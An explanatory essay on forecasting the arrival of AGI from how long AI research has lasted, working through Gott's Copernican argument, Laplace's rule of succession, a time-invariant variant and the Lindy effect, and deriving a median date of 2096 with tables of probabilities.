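# Estimating when AGI will arrive from how long AI research has already lasted

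## What the rule says and why the count starts in 1956

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Researchers have tried to build it for about 70 years and have not yet succeeded. Some forecasters use that fact alone to estimate when AGI will arrive. Under their rule of thumb, the age rule, something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The rule therefore gives even odds that AGI will arrive within another 70 years, which puts the median date at about 2096.

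A forecaster who posts as datscilly gave a common wording of the rule in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020), an online thread in which people posted their dates for human-level AI: "With 50% probability, things will last twice as long as they already have". "Twice as long" refers to the total duration. AI research has lasted 70 years since 1956, so twice as long is 140 years from 1956, or 2096. Someone who mistakenly took the phrase to mean the time remaining would add 140 years to the present and get 2166. The full rule covers every length of time, not just the median. Something of age A lasts at least y more years with probability A/(A + y), which is one half when A and y are both 70.

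The intuition behind the rule is that an observer arrives at an arbitrary moment. In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines walking past a geyser with a sign that gives the time since its last eruption. If the sign reads 100,000 years, an eruption in the next hour would mean that he had arrived at the very end of a very long cycle, which is hard to believe. If it reads ten minutes, an eruption within the hour seems likely (the formula gives 86 per cent). Alexander's median guess for the wait is the time on the sign.

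Each year that passes without AGI makes the rule's median date two years later, because the wait is counted from a year later and is itself a year longer. When datscilly applied the rule in 2020, AI research was 64 years old and the median date was 2084. Six years later, the field is 70 years old and the median date is 2096.

### What is supposed to last

The rule works on any period with a known start, so a forecaster has to specify the period. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander applies it to the wait for an advance as big as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and gets nine more years. For AGI, the period is the time when people are doing AI research but don't yet have AGI.

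AGI would end that period, but so would anything else that stopped the research. In *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, Turchin (2015) counted from 1950 and gave a 50% chance of AI by 2080. A commenter pointed out that the method predicts only when AI research of the present kind will stop, whether or not it succeeds. Others in the discussion said research could end without success if researchers found good reason to think AI impossible, moved on to something more exciting or ran out of resources, or if a nuclear war or an engineered virus stopped them. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, by the organisers of that 2020 thread, adds that people might decide not to build AGI.

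So 2096 is strictly the median date for the end of the wait, and the chance of AGI by then is somewhat below one half. How far below depends on the chance that AI research stops before reaching AGI, which the rule does not supply. One participant in the 2020 thread gave 15 per cent to a collapse, or a stable state of the world, that stops AI research. If such an ending is as likely to come before 2096 as after it, the chance of AGI by 2096 drops from 50 to 42.5 per cent. datscilly thought the correction too small to bother with, having put about 10 per cent on AGI taking 500 years or more, which is close to what the formula gives without it (64/564, or 11 per cent). Leaving out the correction is reasonable for someone who considers a halt this century unlikely, but less so for anyone who expects governments to stop the research.

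### The terms of the dispute

Whether AGI has arrived depends on how it is defined. The definition above follows *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, which Tom Davidson wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In a small firm, for example, the software would have to keep the books, draft contracts, calm angry customers and plan next year's stock as well as the staff do, and cost no more than their wages. The full-length version, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, adds that a collection of narrower systems working together would also qualify.

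The boundary of AGI is still blurry. The philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see from the valley that they will walk into it, but the haze thickens so gradually that they cannot say when they entered. Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that the concept is useful from far off and much less so close up. A few years of doubt about the boundary hardly matter when the age rule gives a wait of 70 years, but they matter a great deal to someone who expects AGI in three.

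Davidson also borrows the terms "inside view" and "outside view" from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. An inside view is a forecast from the details of the case, and an outside view is a forecast from how similar cases went. A couple who want to know when their new kitchen will be ready take the inside view if they add up the weeks for plumbing, tiling and so on in the builder's plan, and the outside view if they ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took. Inside-view forecasters of AGI ask how much computation it would need, which problems remain, and how fast current systems improve. For example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based part of its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on how much AI already speeds up programmers.

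For the outside view, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how many researchers and how much computing power the field was using, and that nobody had built AGI. The age rule uses less information, only the starting date and the fact that nobody has built AGI. One reply in *Greatest Lower Bound for AGI*, an online discussion from around 2018, objects that the method "proves too much" because it gives nearly the same answer for any event that would end something begun in the last century.

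A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before considering a given piece of evidence. Davidson's example is a new building that has stood for about a month. By the age rule, it should stand for about another month. Nobody would accept that, because everybody knew beforehand that buildings usually stand for many years. Davidson concludes that the rule holds only where a thing's age is our main reason for expecting it to last. With AGI, it is much less obvious what anyone knew beforehand, because there are no finished AGI projects to compare it with.

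The age rule is about the median, the value with half the probability on either side. The mean is the ordinary average, and the two can differ widely. If five people wait 2, 3, 4, 5 and 46 minutes for a bus, the median wait is 4 minutes and the mean is 12. Writers on this subject often blur the difference. Davidson and Alexander both say "on average" when they state the rule in plain words, though Alexander's geyser calculation uses the median.

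The slip matters because the two versions give different dates. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have a longer expected future the longer they have already lasted. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, defines it as a mean remaining lifetime proportional to age. If the mean remaining time equals the age at every age, the median remaining time is only 41 per cent of the age. For AI research that is 29 years, which moves the median date from 2096 to 2055. Under the age rule itself, the mean wait is infinite, because enormously long waits, though unlikely, add to the mean without limit.

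The last term is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something ends now, given that it has lasted until now. For adults it climbs with age: a woman of 90 is far likelier to die this year than a woman of 30. The age rule requires the opposite, a hazard rate equal to one divided by the age. For AI research that is 1/70, or about 1.4 per cent a year at present, and it would fall to 0.7 per cent by 2096 if AGI had still not come. (A contributor to *Greatest Lower Bound for AGI* divided 50 per cent by 62 years and got 0.81 per cent a year. That is an average over the whole 62 years, and the rule's rate at the start of them is twice as high.)

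Hazard rates help show where the rule fails. The physicist Carlton Caves applied it to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, its best-known proponent, who was 46.3 years old in May 1993. By the rule, Gott had one chance in three of living past 139. Caves remarks in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that nobody needs a detailed model to judge that prediction. The rule fits a scientific journal better, because a journal faces its worst dangers early and becomes established if it survives them. It is unclear whether AI research resembles a journal. A project that accumulates partial results may become more likely to succeed each year, in which case the rule gives dates that are too late.

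### The Dartmouth workshop

The count usually starts in the summer of 1956, with a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon had proposed it in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which historians credit with introducing the term "artificial intelligence". They asked for "a 2 month, 10 man study", based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they thought one summer might bring a significant advance on at least one of these.

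The event ran for six to eight weeks. Between three and about eight people came to the daily sessions, and only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. Researchers had already discussed thinking machines at the Macy conferences and at a 1951 cybernetics congress in Paris.

The count starts in 1956 because the organisers set out to reproduce intelligence in general, and Davidson notes that AGI has been one of the field's central aims ever since. The rule counts only failures as evidence, so it makes sense to start when people began trying. We learn more about how hard something is to build from a year of serious attempts than from a century in which nobody tries. The organisers also believed that serious attempts could begin at once, because they thought the main obstacle was writing the programs, not the capacity of the machines.

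Starting the count a few years before or after 1956 makes little difference. Turchin's start date of 1950 would move today's median from 2096 to 2102. A much later start date, or counting researchers instead of years, moves the median far more.

### The relation to the doomsday argument

The same reasoning appears in the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 and the philosopher John Leslie later championed. That argument is about human extinction and usually counts births instead of years. If a person's place in the birth order of all humans who will ever live is as good as random, there is a 95 per cent chance that it does not fall in the first twentieth. By Leslie's figure, about 60 billion people have been born so far, so with 95 per cent confidence the total will stay below 1.2 trillion. With a steady population of ten billion and lives of 80 years,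 humanity would reach that total in roughly 9,000 years.

The version closest to the age rule counts years. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, Gott (1993) assumed only that the reader is a random intelligent observer, and derived a total lifespan for our species of 0.2 million to 8 million years, at 95 per cent confidence. If humanity is 200,000 years old, the one-sided 95 per cent limit is 9,000 more years when counting births, but 3.8 million more when counting years. AGI forecasts likewise depend on whether forecasters count years or researchers.

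A person can reject the doomsday argument and still accept the age rule. The doomsday argument requires people to treat their own birth as a random draw from all human births, including future ones. The age rule, applied to AI, requires only that there be nothing special about when someone looks at the field.

Forecasters disagree about how to use the figure of 2096. Some think the age of AI research gives a usable estimate by itself, at least for anyone who does not trust more detailed models. Davidson argues that age has to be combined with starting odds drawn from comparable technologies, as the example of the month-old building suggests. Others would base the estimate on the state of the technology, because they consider what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving to be better evidence than the number of years since 1956.

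## The argument from a random moment of observation

The best-known argument for the age rule comes from J. Richard Gott, who thought of it on a summer holiday in 1969. He visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he had no special knowledge of East-West relations. But he had come because he happened to be in Europe, not to see the Wall built or pulled down, so his visit fell at an arbitrary moment in its existence.

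The Wall's existence, however long it turns out to be, has four equal quarters, and an arbitrary visit has one chance in two of falling in the middle two. If the visit comes at the start of them, a quarter of the Wall's life is over and three quarters remain, so the future is three times as long as the past. If it comes at the end, the future is a third as long as the past. With a past of eight years, the limits are 2.67 and 24 more years. Gott told a friend that there was a 50 per cent chance that the Wall would end between those limits. It fell in November 1989, 20 years after his visit.

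One correct prediction at even odds is weak evidence for a method. Gott published his only after the Wall had fallen, and we might never have heard of it if the Wall had stood until 2000. His median guess would have been eight more years, which was twelve too few. The argument deserves attention for its reasoning, which uses no fact about Berlin except the Wall's age.

### The formula

The same calculation works for any age and any level of confidence. Let T be the total duration of something and a its age when someone observes it. The observer doesn't know T, but the fraction of the duration that has already passed, a/T, must lie between 0 and 1. The temporal Copernican principle is the assumption that nothing is special about the moment of observation, which makes every value of that fraction equally likely. So there is one chance in ten that the fraction is below one tenth, one chance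 in three that it is below one third, and so on.

More than x years remain if T is greater than a + x. A longer total makes the age a smaller fraction of it, so this is the same condition as a/T being less than a/(a + x). The chance of a fraction below a/(a + x) is just a/(a + x). Therefore:

chance that more than x years remain = a/(a + x)

Setting x equal to a gives a/(2a), or one half, so the median remaining time is a. A 95 per cent interval leaves out the first and last fortieth of the total duration. The future is 39 times as long as the past when one fortieth has passed, and 1/39 as long when 39 fortieths have passed. With 95 per cent confidence, the remaining time is therefore between a/39 and 39a. Gott chose this interval because it is the usual scientific standard, and has since tested it on New York plays and world leaders with good results. The interval is very wide, since its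 upper limit is always 1,521 times its lower one.

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Carlton Caves, a critic of the argument, gives a version that measures something's remaining duration in multiples of its present age. The probability that the remaining duration is at least Y times the present age is 1/(1 + Y). The chance is therefore one in three that it is at least twice the present age, and one in four that it is at least three times the present age.

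The formula can be applied to an event that people are waiting for, such as AGI, as well as to an existing thing like the Berlin Wall, because a wait also has a beginning, an age and an end. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) describes two such forecasts. In October 1999 a reporter asked Gott when the Dow Jones share index would next have a record one-day fall. The last had come 723 days earlier, so he gave a 95 per cent interval from November 1999 to December 2076. The next record fall came in April 2000. In 1996 he forecast that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would win again after at least two more years but before 5077. They won in 2005.

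Each of these waits, like the wait for AGI, could end without the event happening, and Gott allowed for that. The wait for a record fall would end if people stopped recording the index, and the baseball forecast held only if the team still existed.

### Why a random moment is not quite enough

The most robust version of the argument makes no assumption about how long things usually last. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, imagines estimating each person's remaining lifespan once in every year of their life, each time assuming that it equals their current age. Half of the estimates are too short and half are too long, no matter how long people actually live.

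Suppose that AGI arrives in 2036, 80 years after the Dartmouth workshop, and that someone applied the rule in every year in between. Every median date forecast before 1996 would be too early. In 1966, for instance, the median was 1976. Every median date forecast after 1996 would be too late, including today's 2096. The forecasts would be split evenly between too early and too late, and the same would be true for any other date of arrival.

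But the balance holds only for all those forecasters together. It also holds across human lives, yet no 80-year-old has an even chance of reaching 160. Once the observer knows the age, the chance of lasting as long again depends on how likely each total duration was beforehand. For AI research at 70 years, it depends on how likely a total of 70 to 140 years was compared with a longer one. For this reason, Caves accepts the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale. A participant in a LessWrong forum discussion made the same point, that the random moment provides a likelihood but a forecast also requires a prior.

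### The Bayesian version

Gott has a second derivation that includes a prior. He took it from P. Buch, a critic who had written to *Nature* about his original article. It uses Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities when new evidence comes in. The theorem multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

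Gott illustrates the theorem with two urns, one holding balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other holding balls numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone picks an urn at random and draws ball number 7. The chance of that draw is 1 in 10 with the 10-ball urn and 1 in 1,000 with the 1,000-ball urn, so the odds are 100 to 1 that the ball came from the 10-ball urn.

Durations work the same way. If AI research lasts T years before AGI arrives, and someone looks at it in a randomly chosen year of that period, the chance of finding it in any particular year is 1/T. That is 1 in 100 if the total is 100 years and 1 in 1,000 if it is 1,000 years. Finding the field at age 70 therefore favours a total of 100 years over 1,000 by ten to one, and rules out any total below 70.

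Gott uses a prior that the statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended for positive quantities of unknown size, in which the probability of each total duration T is proportional to 1/T. This gives every doubling the same probability, so a total of 70 to 140 years is as likely as one of 140 to 280 or one of 280 to 560. Someone might hold this prior if they had no idea whether the thing would last for days or for centuries.

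Multiplying the prior of 1/T by the likelihood of 1/T gives 1/T², so each doubling now has half the probability of the one before. For AI at age 70, the total is between 70 and 140 years with probability 1/2, between 140 and 280 with probability 1/4, and between 280 and 560 with probability 1/8. The chance that the total exceeds T is a/T, which is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. Substituting a + x for T gives a/(a + x), the same formula as before.

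Jeffreys had used the same reasoning in 1939 to estimate how many trams a town has. A traveller arrives in a town of unknown size that numbers its trams from 1 upwards, and the first tram he sees is number 100. By Jeffreys's calculation, there is an even chance that the town has 200 or more trams and a one in ten chance that it has 1,000 or more.

The Pareto distribution also explains why the age rule has an infinite mean but a finite median. The mean is the sum of each possible total multiplied by its probability. Totals between 70 and 140 years contribute 48.5 years to the mean. Totals between 140 and 280 are twice as long and half as likely, so they contribute another 48.5. Every later doubling adds the same amount, and because there is no last doubling, the sum grows without limit. The median is 140 years because half the probability lies below that figure, however far above it the other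 half extends.

A forecaster can get a finite mean by ruling out very long waits, but the mean then depends almost entirely on the cut-off. If the total duration cannot exceed 10,000 years, the mean wait from now is about 280 years. If the limit is a million years, it is about 600. The median barely moves, from 2095 to 2096, so Ord is less worried about using the distribution for medians than for means.

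### Whether the prior is reasonable

Gott defends the 1/T prior partly on the ground that it agrees with the argument from a random moment. Monton and Kierland point out in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* that this doesn't help anyone who doubts that the moment is random. They prefer an argument from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. A visitor to a park full of unfamiliar geysers might read on a sign that one of them has been shooting for ten minutes, and forecast how much longer it will continue. If he then notices that he misread the sign and it has been shooting for ten years, and he really knows nothing about geysers, he should keep the same numbers and replace "minutes" with "years". Jaynes proved that the 1/T prior is the only one whose forecasts stay the same under such a change of scale and don't depend on when the visitor arrived.

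Geysers may have a typical lifespan. Gott uses the prior because he doesn't know what it is. If the visitor did know, for example, that geysers of this kind always stop within the hour, he would be foolish to forecast another ten years.

Nobody is completely ignorant about AI research, either. When the Dartmouth workshop ended, the field was less than two months old. The rule would then have given it an even chance of producing AGI within another two months, a more optimistic forecast than even the organisers had made. Monton and Kierland concede that Jaynes's argument rarely applies exactly in practice, because people usually know something about the scale of what they are forecasting.

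However, the absurd forecast for 1956 matters less today, because totals below 70 years are now impossible and only the part of the prior above 70 years still counts. The median date now depends on whether someone in 1956 should have thought a total of 140 to 280 years as likely as one of 70 to 140, and likewise for each further doubling. The median comes before 2096 if the 70-to-140 range deserved more probability, relative to all longer totals, than the 1/T prior gives it, and after 2096 if it deserved less.

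Another objection is that a forecaster seems to start again from the same prior each time he uses the rule, whereas Bayes's theorem requires him to start from the probabilities he held after the previous observation. Monton and Kierland show that both procedures give the same answer. In 2020, when AI research was 64 years old, the rule gave a 64/140 chance that the wait for AGI would last beyond 2096 and a 64/70 chance that it would last beyond 2026. Since the wait has lasted to 2026, the updated chance that it will last beyond 2096 is the first figure divided by the second, which is one half. The rule gives the same chance when applied afresh at age 70. A forecaster who accepted the prior in 2020 is therefore right to move his median from 2084 to 2096 after six more years without AGI.

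A sceptic could also decline to forecast at all. The philosopher Elliott Sober holds that people without data on how long something lasts should collect some. Monton and Kierland reply that Sober would then have to be no more surprised to see a geyser stop after millions of years than after a few seconds, which few people would accept. Sometimes there is also no data to collect, as Gott points out about the space programmes of other intelligent species. The same applies to their attempts at AGI.

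Monton had earlier argued with Roush, in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), that Gott's reasoning refutes itself. In 2005 Monton added a note to that paper saying he now thought Gott "mostly right", as long as there is no other information. That condition is hard to meet for AI. It is easier to accept Monton and Kierland's weaker claim that, in many cases, a greater age is a reason to expect a longer future, even if the amount differs from Gott's.

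### The dates for AGI

With a start in 1956 and an age of 70, the formula gives these dates for the end of the wait.

| Date | Further years | Chance that the wait is over |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2028 | 1.8 | 2.5% |
| End of 2030 | 4 | 5.4% |
| End of 2036 | 10 | 12.5% |
| About 2050 | 23 | 25% |
| 2096 | 70 | 50% |
| 2236 | 210 | 75% |
| About 4756 | 2,730 | 97.5% |

The 95 per cent interval runs from the first row to the last, or about 1.8 to 2,730 more years. The middle 50 per cent interval, which Gott used at the Berlin Wall, runs from about 2050 to 2236.

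The early rows may matter more than the median to someone preparing for AGI. Turchin, in *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, argues that safety researchers should look for the earliest possible date of dangerous AI instead of the median. The age rule gives some probability to every future year, including the next one, so it has no earliest date. But it puts the chance of AGI in the next ten years at about one in eight, which is large enough to justify preparing even if 2096 is the right median.

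Alexey Turchin, who works at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, had applied Gott's method to AI in 2015, in *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*. He thought AGI so unusual a task that there was little else to base a prior on. Besides his median date of 2080, he gave a 95 per cent chance of AI within the next 1,300 years, and remarked that few people would disagree. That figure is slightly too high. With a start in 1950, the field was 65 years old. With 95 per cent probability, its total duration is at most 20 times that, or 1,300 years, but 65 of those had already passed, which leaves 1,235. (Turchin went on to weight the years by the amount of research done in them, and got a far earlier date.)

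A few years later, someone on LessWrong asked for a lower bound on the date of AGI, and one reply used Gott's method with a start in 1956. The field was 62 years old, so the method gave even odds of AGI within another 62 years, which also comes to 2080. The two dates agree by coincidence, because starting the count six years later moves the median six years earlier, and making the forecast three years later adds those six years back.

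### The same date for everything

This LessWrong reply drew the objection that the method "proves too much". The rule does give nearly the same date for any two waits that began at about the same time. For example, astronomers began listening for radio signals from other civilisations in 1960 and have not found any. The rule gives an even chance that they will find one by 2092, four years before its median date for AGI. Hardly anyone who follows both fields would put the two events so close together.

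A commenter on Turchin's post ran into the same difficulty after listing when various institutions would have a 75 per cent chance of being gone. The dates were 2069 for Google, 2135 for Microsoft, 2732 for the United States and 4862 for Britain. Another commenter saw no plausible reason to expect Microsoft to outlast Google, or Britain to outlast the United States. The calculation gives Microsoft and Britain later dates only because they are older.

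A forecaster who considers only how long a wait has lasted must make the same forecast for any two waits of equal age. To get different dates for AGI and for alien signals, the forecaster would have to use other information, such as how fast AI systems have been improving. One participant in the LessWrong exchange defended the calculation as a straightforward use of the Copernican principle, but added that this isn't always the best approach. Another was willing to start from such a prior if the forecaster then adjusts it heavily for any available evidence. The objection is therefore a good reason to use more than the age rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong as a starting point.

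A related doubt was whether the method works for things that don't exist yet. One of Turchin's commenters asked whether we should be 75 per cent confident of a working EmDrive, a proposed spacecraft engine that needs no propellant, by 2057. A reply in the same discussion limited the method to cases where people are making a clear effort to build something physically possible. AGI seems to qualify, since human brains already do the tasks in question and thousands of researchers are trying to build machines that can. But physical possibility can't be inferred from how long a research effort has lasted, so even defenders of the method use other knowledge to decide where to apply it.

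Gott accepts that better information should replace his estimate. He compares the estimate to an X-ray telescope that can place a source only within a box one degree wide. If a better telescope places the source within a box half a degree wide, the first was still right, only less precise. In May 1993, for instance, his rule predicted that President Clinton would have between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The record of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. The constitutional limits on a president's time in office narrowed it further, to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton left after 2,795.

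The comparison works well for Clinton because each interval lies inside the one before, but forecasts of AGI don't always do this. Someone who uses the state of the technology to predict AGI between 2035 and 2050 has narrowed the age rule's interval. A prediction of 2027 contradicts the rule, which gives less than one chance in forty that AGI will arrive that early. Anyone who makes that prediction must believe that the evidence from the technology is strong enough to outweigh those odds.

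## The argument from an unknown constant rate, and the Lindy effect

A forecaster can also derive the age rule without assuming anything about the moment of observation. This argument treats each year of AI research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails, with a chance of success that is unknown but the same every year. A long run of failures suggests that this chance is small and therefore that the remaining wait will be long.

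The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the calculation about two centuries ago. He imagined an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, and every ball so far has been white. The observed frequency of black balls is zero, but the urn may still contain some. Laplace wanted to know the chance that the next ball is black.

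### Laplace's rule

Let p be the chance of success on each trial. Laplace used a uniform prior, in which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the trials begin. This is like dropping a marker at random on a line one metre long and setting p to its distance in metres from the left end. Each trial is then another random drop on the same line, and it succeeds if it lands to the left of the marker, which has probability p.

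If n trials all fail, the marker is the leftmost of n + 1 points. Each of these points is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the chance of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1). By the same argument, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that another failure follows n failures, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The rest is the chance of success:

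chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures = 1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession for a run with no successes. After s successes in n trials, the rule gives the next trial a (s + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success, which is the observed frequency after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Laplace's example was the sunrise. If the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, the rule puts the odds that it will rise tomorrow at about 1.8 million to one. He added that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident.

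The chance of a longer run of failures follows in the same way. The chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1), and dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives:

chance that the next m trials all fail = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

This equals one half when m is n + 1. After ten failures, for example, the next eleven trials have an even chance of all failing. The median further run of failures is therefore about as long as the run so far.

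After 70 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 chance of AGI in the next year and an even chance of no AGI in the next 71 years, which almost exactly matches the age rule. But the formula also gives an even chance of success on the first trial, which is why it typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, as *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out.

### Whether a trial is a year or a decade

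It is obvious what counts as a trial when drawing balls from an urn, but when observing a stretch of time, we have to choose. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show how much this choice matters with an imaginary region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Its architects want to know the chance that the next ten years will also pass without an earthquake.

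Ada, the chief seismologist, treats the past decade as one trial without an earthquake. By Laplace's rule, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 1/3, so the chance of a quiet decade is 2/3. Her assistant Byron treats the same decade as ten trials of a year each. By the same rule, he gets a chance of 11/21, or 52 per cent, for ten more quiet years. Their answers differ because they divide the decade into different numbers of trials.

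This is because Ada and Byron began with different priors. A uniform prior on the chance of an earthquake per decade gives a quiet decade a probability of 1/2. A uniform prior on the chance per year gives ten quiet years a probability of only 1/11. Byron had therefore expected an earthquake much sooner than Ada had, although neither knew anything about the region.

Under Laplace's rule, the median further wait for AGI is the time so far plus the length of one trial. After 70 years of AI research, that is 71 years if a trial is a year, 80 years if a trial is a decade, and 140 years if the whole history of the field counts as one failed trial. Choosing between days, months and years hardly changes the result after 70 years, but a forecasting rule shouldn't depend on the unit at all.

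### A rule without units

One repair is to make the trials shorter and shorter. Suppose that T years have passed without success, and divide them into N equal trials. The next t years then contain Nt/T trials of the same length. By Laplace's rule, the chance that all of them fail is (N + 1)/(N + Nt/T + 1). As N grows, the two 1s matter less and less, and the result approaches:

chance of no success in the next t years = 1/(1 + t/T)

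Sevilla and Erdil credit Eric Neyman with the idea of taking this limit and call the result the time-invariant Laplace's rule. It is the same as Gott's formula. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by T gives T/(T + t), and Gott's version is a/(a + x), where a is the time so far and x is the further wait. The table of AGI dates in the previous section therefore applies here unchanged.

A second derivation shows that the two arguments supporting these dates are less independent than they might seem. Suppose that events happen at an unknown average rate of λ per year. Jaynes's argument about units, applied to this rate, leads to a prior proportional to 1/λ. After S events in T years, this prior gives a probability of 1/(1 + t/T)^S that no events will happen in the next t years.

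This works well for events that happen repeatedly. For instance, Chile had 14 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more between 1906 and 2022. If we leave out the first, which only marks the start of the record, the formula gave a 56 per cent chance in mid-2022 of another before 2030. But for something that has never happened, S is zero, and anything raised to the power zero is 1, so the formula would imply that AGI is certain never to arrive. The 1/λ prior puts so much weight on rates close to zero that no number of failures can produce a sensible forecast.

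Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one "virtual success", an imaginary event that makes very low rates less likely. They say in a note that this has the same effect as assuming a random moment of observation. The 1/λ prior on rates implies Gott's 1/T prior on total durations, and the virtual success adds the extra factor of 1/T that Gott got from the random moment. So a forecaster who rejects the assumption of a random moment needs another reason to think that the yearly chance of AGI is probably not tiny.

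The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* offers a simple model without a virtual success, in which every doubling of a problem's difficulty is equally likely up to some maximum. If difficulty is measured in years of AI research, the median date for AGI is about 2221 with a maximum of 1,000 years and about 2793 with a maximum of 10,000 years. With the virtual success, the median falls only to about 2087 with the 1,000-year maximum and stays close to 2096 with the 10,000-year maximum.

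Another of their derivations uses a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives shorter computer programs higher probability. It includes only programs that print k zeros, for failure, and then ones. A standard way of writing the number k in binary gives each program a probability proportional to 1/k², which again leads to the age rule. However, there are more compact ways of writing large numbers, which would give long waits more weight.

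The time-invariant rule replaces Laplace's but shares most of its weaknesses. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it gives poor guidance when people have good reason to expect a long wait and haven't been waiting for long, which was the situation in 1956.

### The Lindy effect

Writers had described the same pattern in careers and books long before anyone applied this mathematics to AI. The name "Lindy effect" comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met to discuss their trade. In 1964 the writer Albert Goldman reported their belief that overexposure ended careers. They thought a comedian with a weekly television show would soon use up his material, while one who kept to occasional specials could last for decades. This differs considerably from the modern idea, and Ord doubts that Goldman was describing the same principle.

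Benoît Mandelbrot gave the modern version, which he called Lindy's Law, in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982). It states that however large a person's collected works already are, they will on average grow by the same amount again. Nassim Taleb extended the law in *Antifragile* (2012) to everything without a natural limit to its lifespan. If a book has been in print for 40 years, Taleb expects it to stay in print for another 40, and if it survives ten more years, he expects another 50. He also writes that each year of survival doubles the remaining life expectancy, but in his own example ten years increase it by only a quarter. *Lindy's Law* (Eliazar, 2017) describes things that follow this pattern as "anti-ageing".

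*The longer it has taken, the longer it will take* applies the same mathematics to late projects. If completion times follow a Pareto distribution, a project that has overrun has more time left, on average, than it had at the start. The effort to build AGI would be such a project.

### Why the mean and the median need different exponents

The Lindy effect has no agreed definition. Ord distinguishes a broad version, in which the expected remaining time grows with age, from a narrow version, in which it equals the age. A constant hazard rate is the boundary of the broad version, because the expected remaining time then stays the same at every age. For example, a radioactive atom that has existed for a million years is as likely to decay this year as a new one of the same kind. If the hazard rate falls with age, the expected remaining time grows.

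The narrow version requires the hazard rate to fall with age so that it equals α/t at age t, where α is a fixed number. Durations then follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α, and the chance that something of age a lasts at least x more years is a/(a + x) raised to the power α.

Setting this chance to one half gives the median remaining time, a × (2^(1/α) − 1), which equals the age only if α is 1. Integrating the chance over all future times gives the mean remaining time, which is a/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. The mean equals the age only if α is 2. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* adapts a proof by Eliazar that durations must follow a Pareto distribution if the mean remaining time is proportional to age at every age.

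Mandelbrot's version, which is about averages, requires an exponent of 2, and the age rule requires an exponent of 1. In 2021, Taleb suggested a mechanism that gives an exponent of one half. In his model, a thing's health goes up and down at random, and the thing ends when its health first falls to a minimum level. The median remaining time is then three times the age.

The choice makes a large difference for AI research at age 70.

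| Exponent | Chance of an end per year, now | Chance of an end within ten years | Median date | Mean further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Taleb's random walk) | 0.7% | 6.5% | 2236 | Infinite |
| 1 (age rule) | 1.4% | 12.5% | 2096 | Infinite |
| 2 (mean equals age) | 2.9% | 23.4% | 2055 | 70 years |

The random walk seems a poor model of AI research because it implies that the distance to AGI is as likely to grow as to shrink, whereas researchers build on earlier results. To choose between the other two exponents, we need to know why the hazard rate falls.

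### How constant rates can look like a falling one

Taleb attributes the Lindy effect to some things becoming more robust as they survive shocks. Ord shows that the effect can arise without this, as long as some things are more fragile than others.

Suppose that a city has many new restaurants. Half are badly run and have a fixed 50 per cent chance of closing each year, and half are well run and have a fixed 5 per cent chance. In the first year, 27.5 per cent of the restaurants close. The badly run ones close faster, so they make up a shrinking share of those that remain, and the closure rate falls to 20.5 per cent in the second year and 14.8 per cent in the third. After ten years it is about 5 per cent, because nearly all the survivors are well run. Someone who saw only the overall rates might wrongly conclude that each restaurant becomes less likely to close as it ages.

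There is only one field of AI research, so the mixture here is of hypotheses about its yearly chance of producing AGI. Suppose someone in 1956 thought it equally likely that this chance was 10 per cent or 1 per cent. Their estimate for the first year would have been the average, 5.5 per cent. Seventy years without AGI are almost 800 times more likely if the true chance is 1 per cent, so their estimate would now be very close to 1 per cent. It would have fallen even if AI research had not changed, because they would have learned that AGI was harder to build than they had expected.

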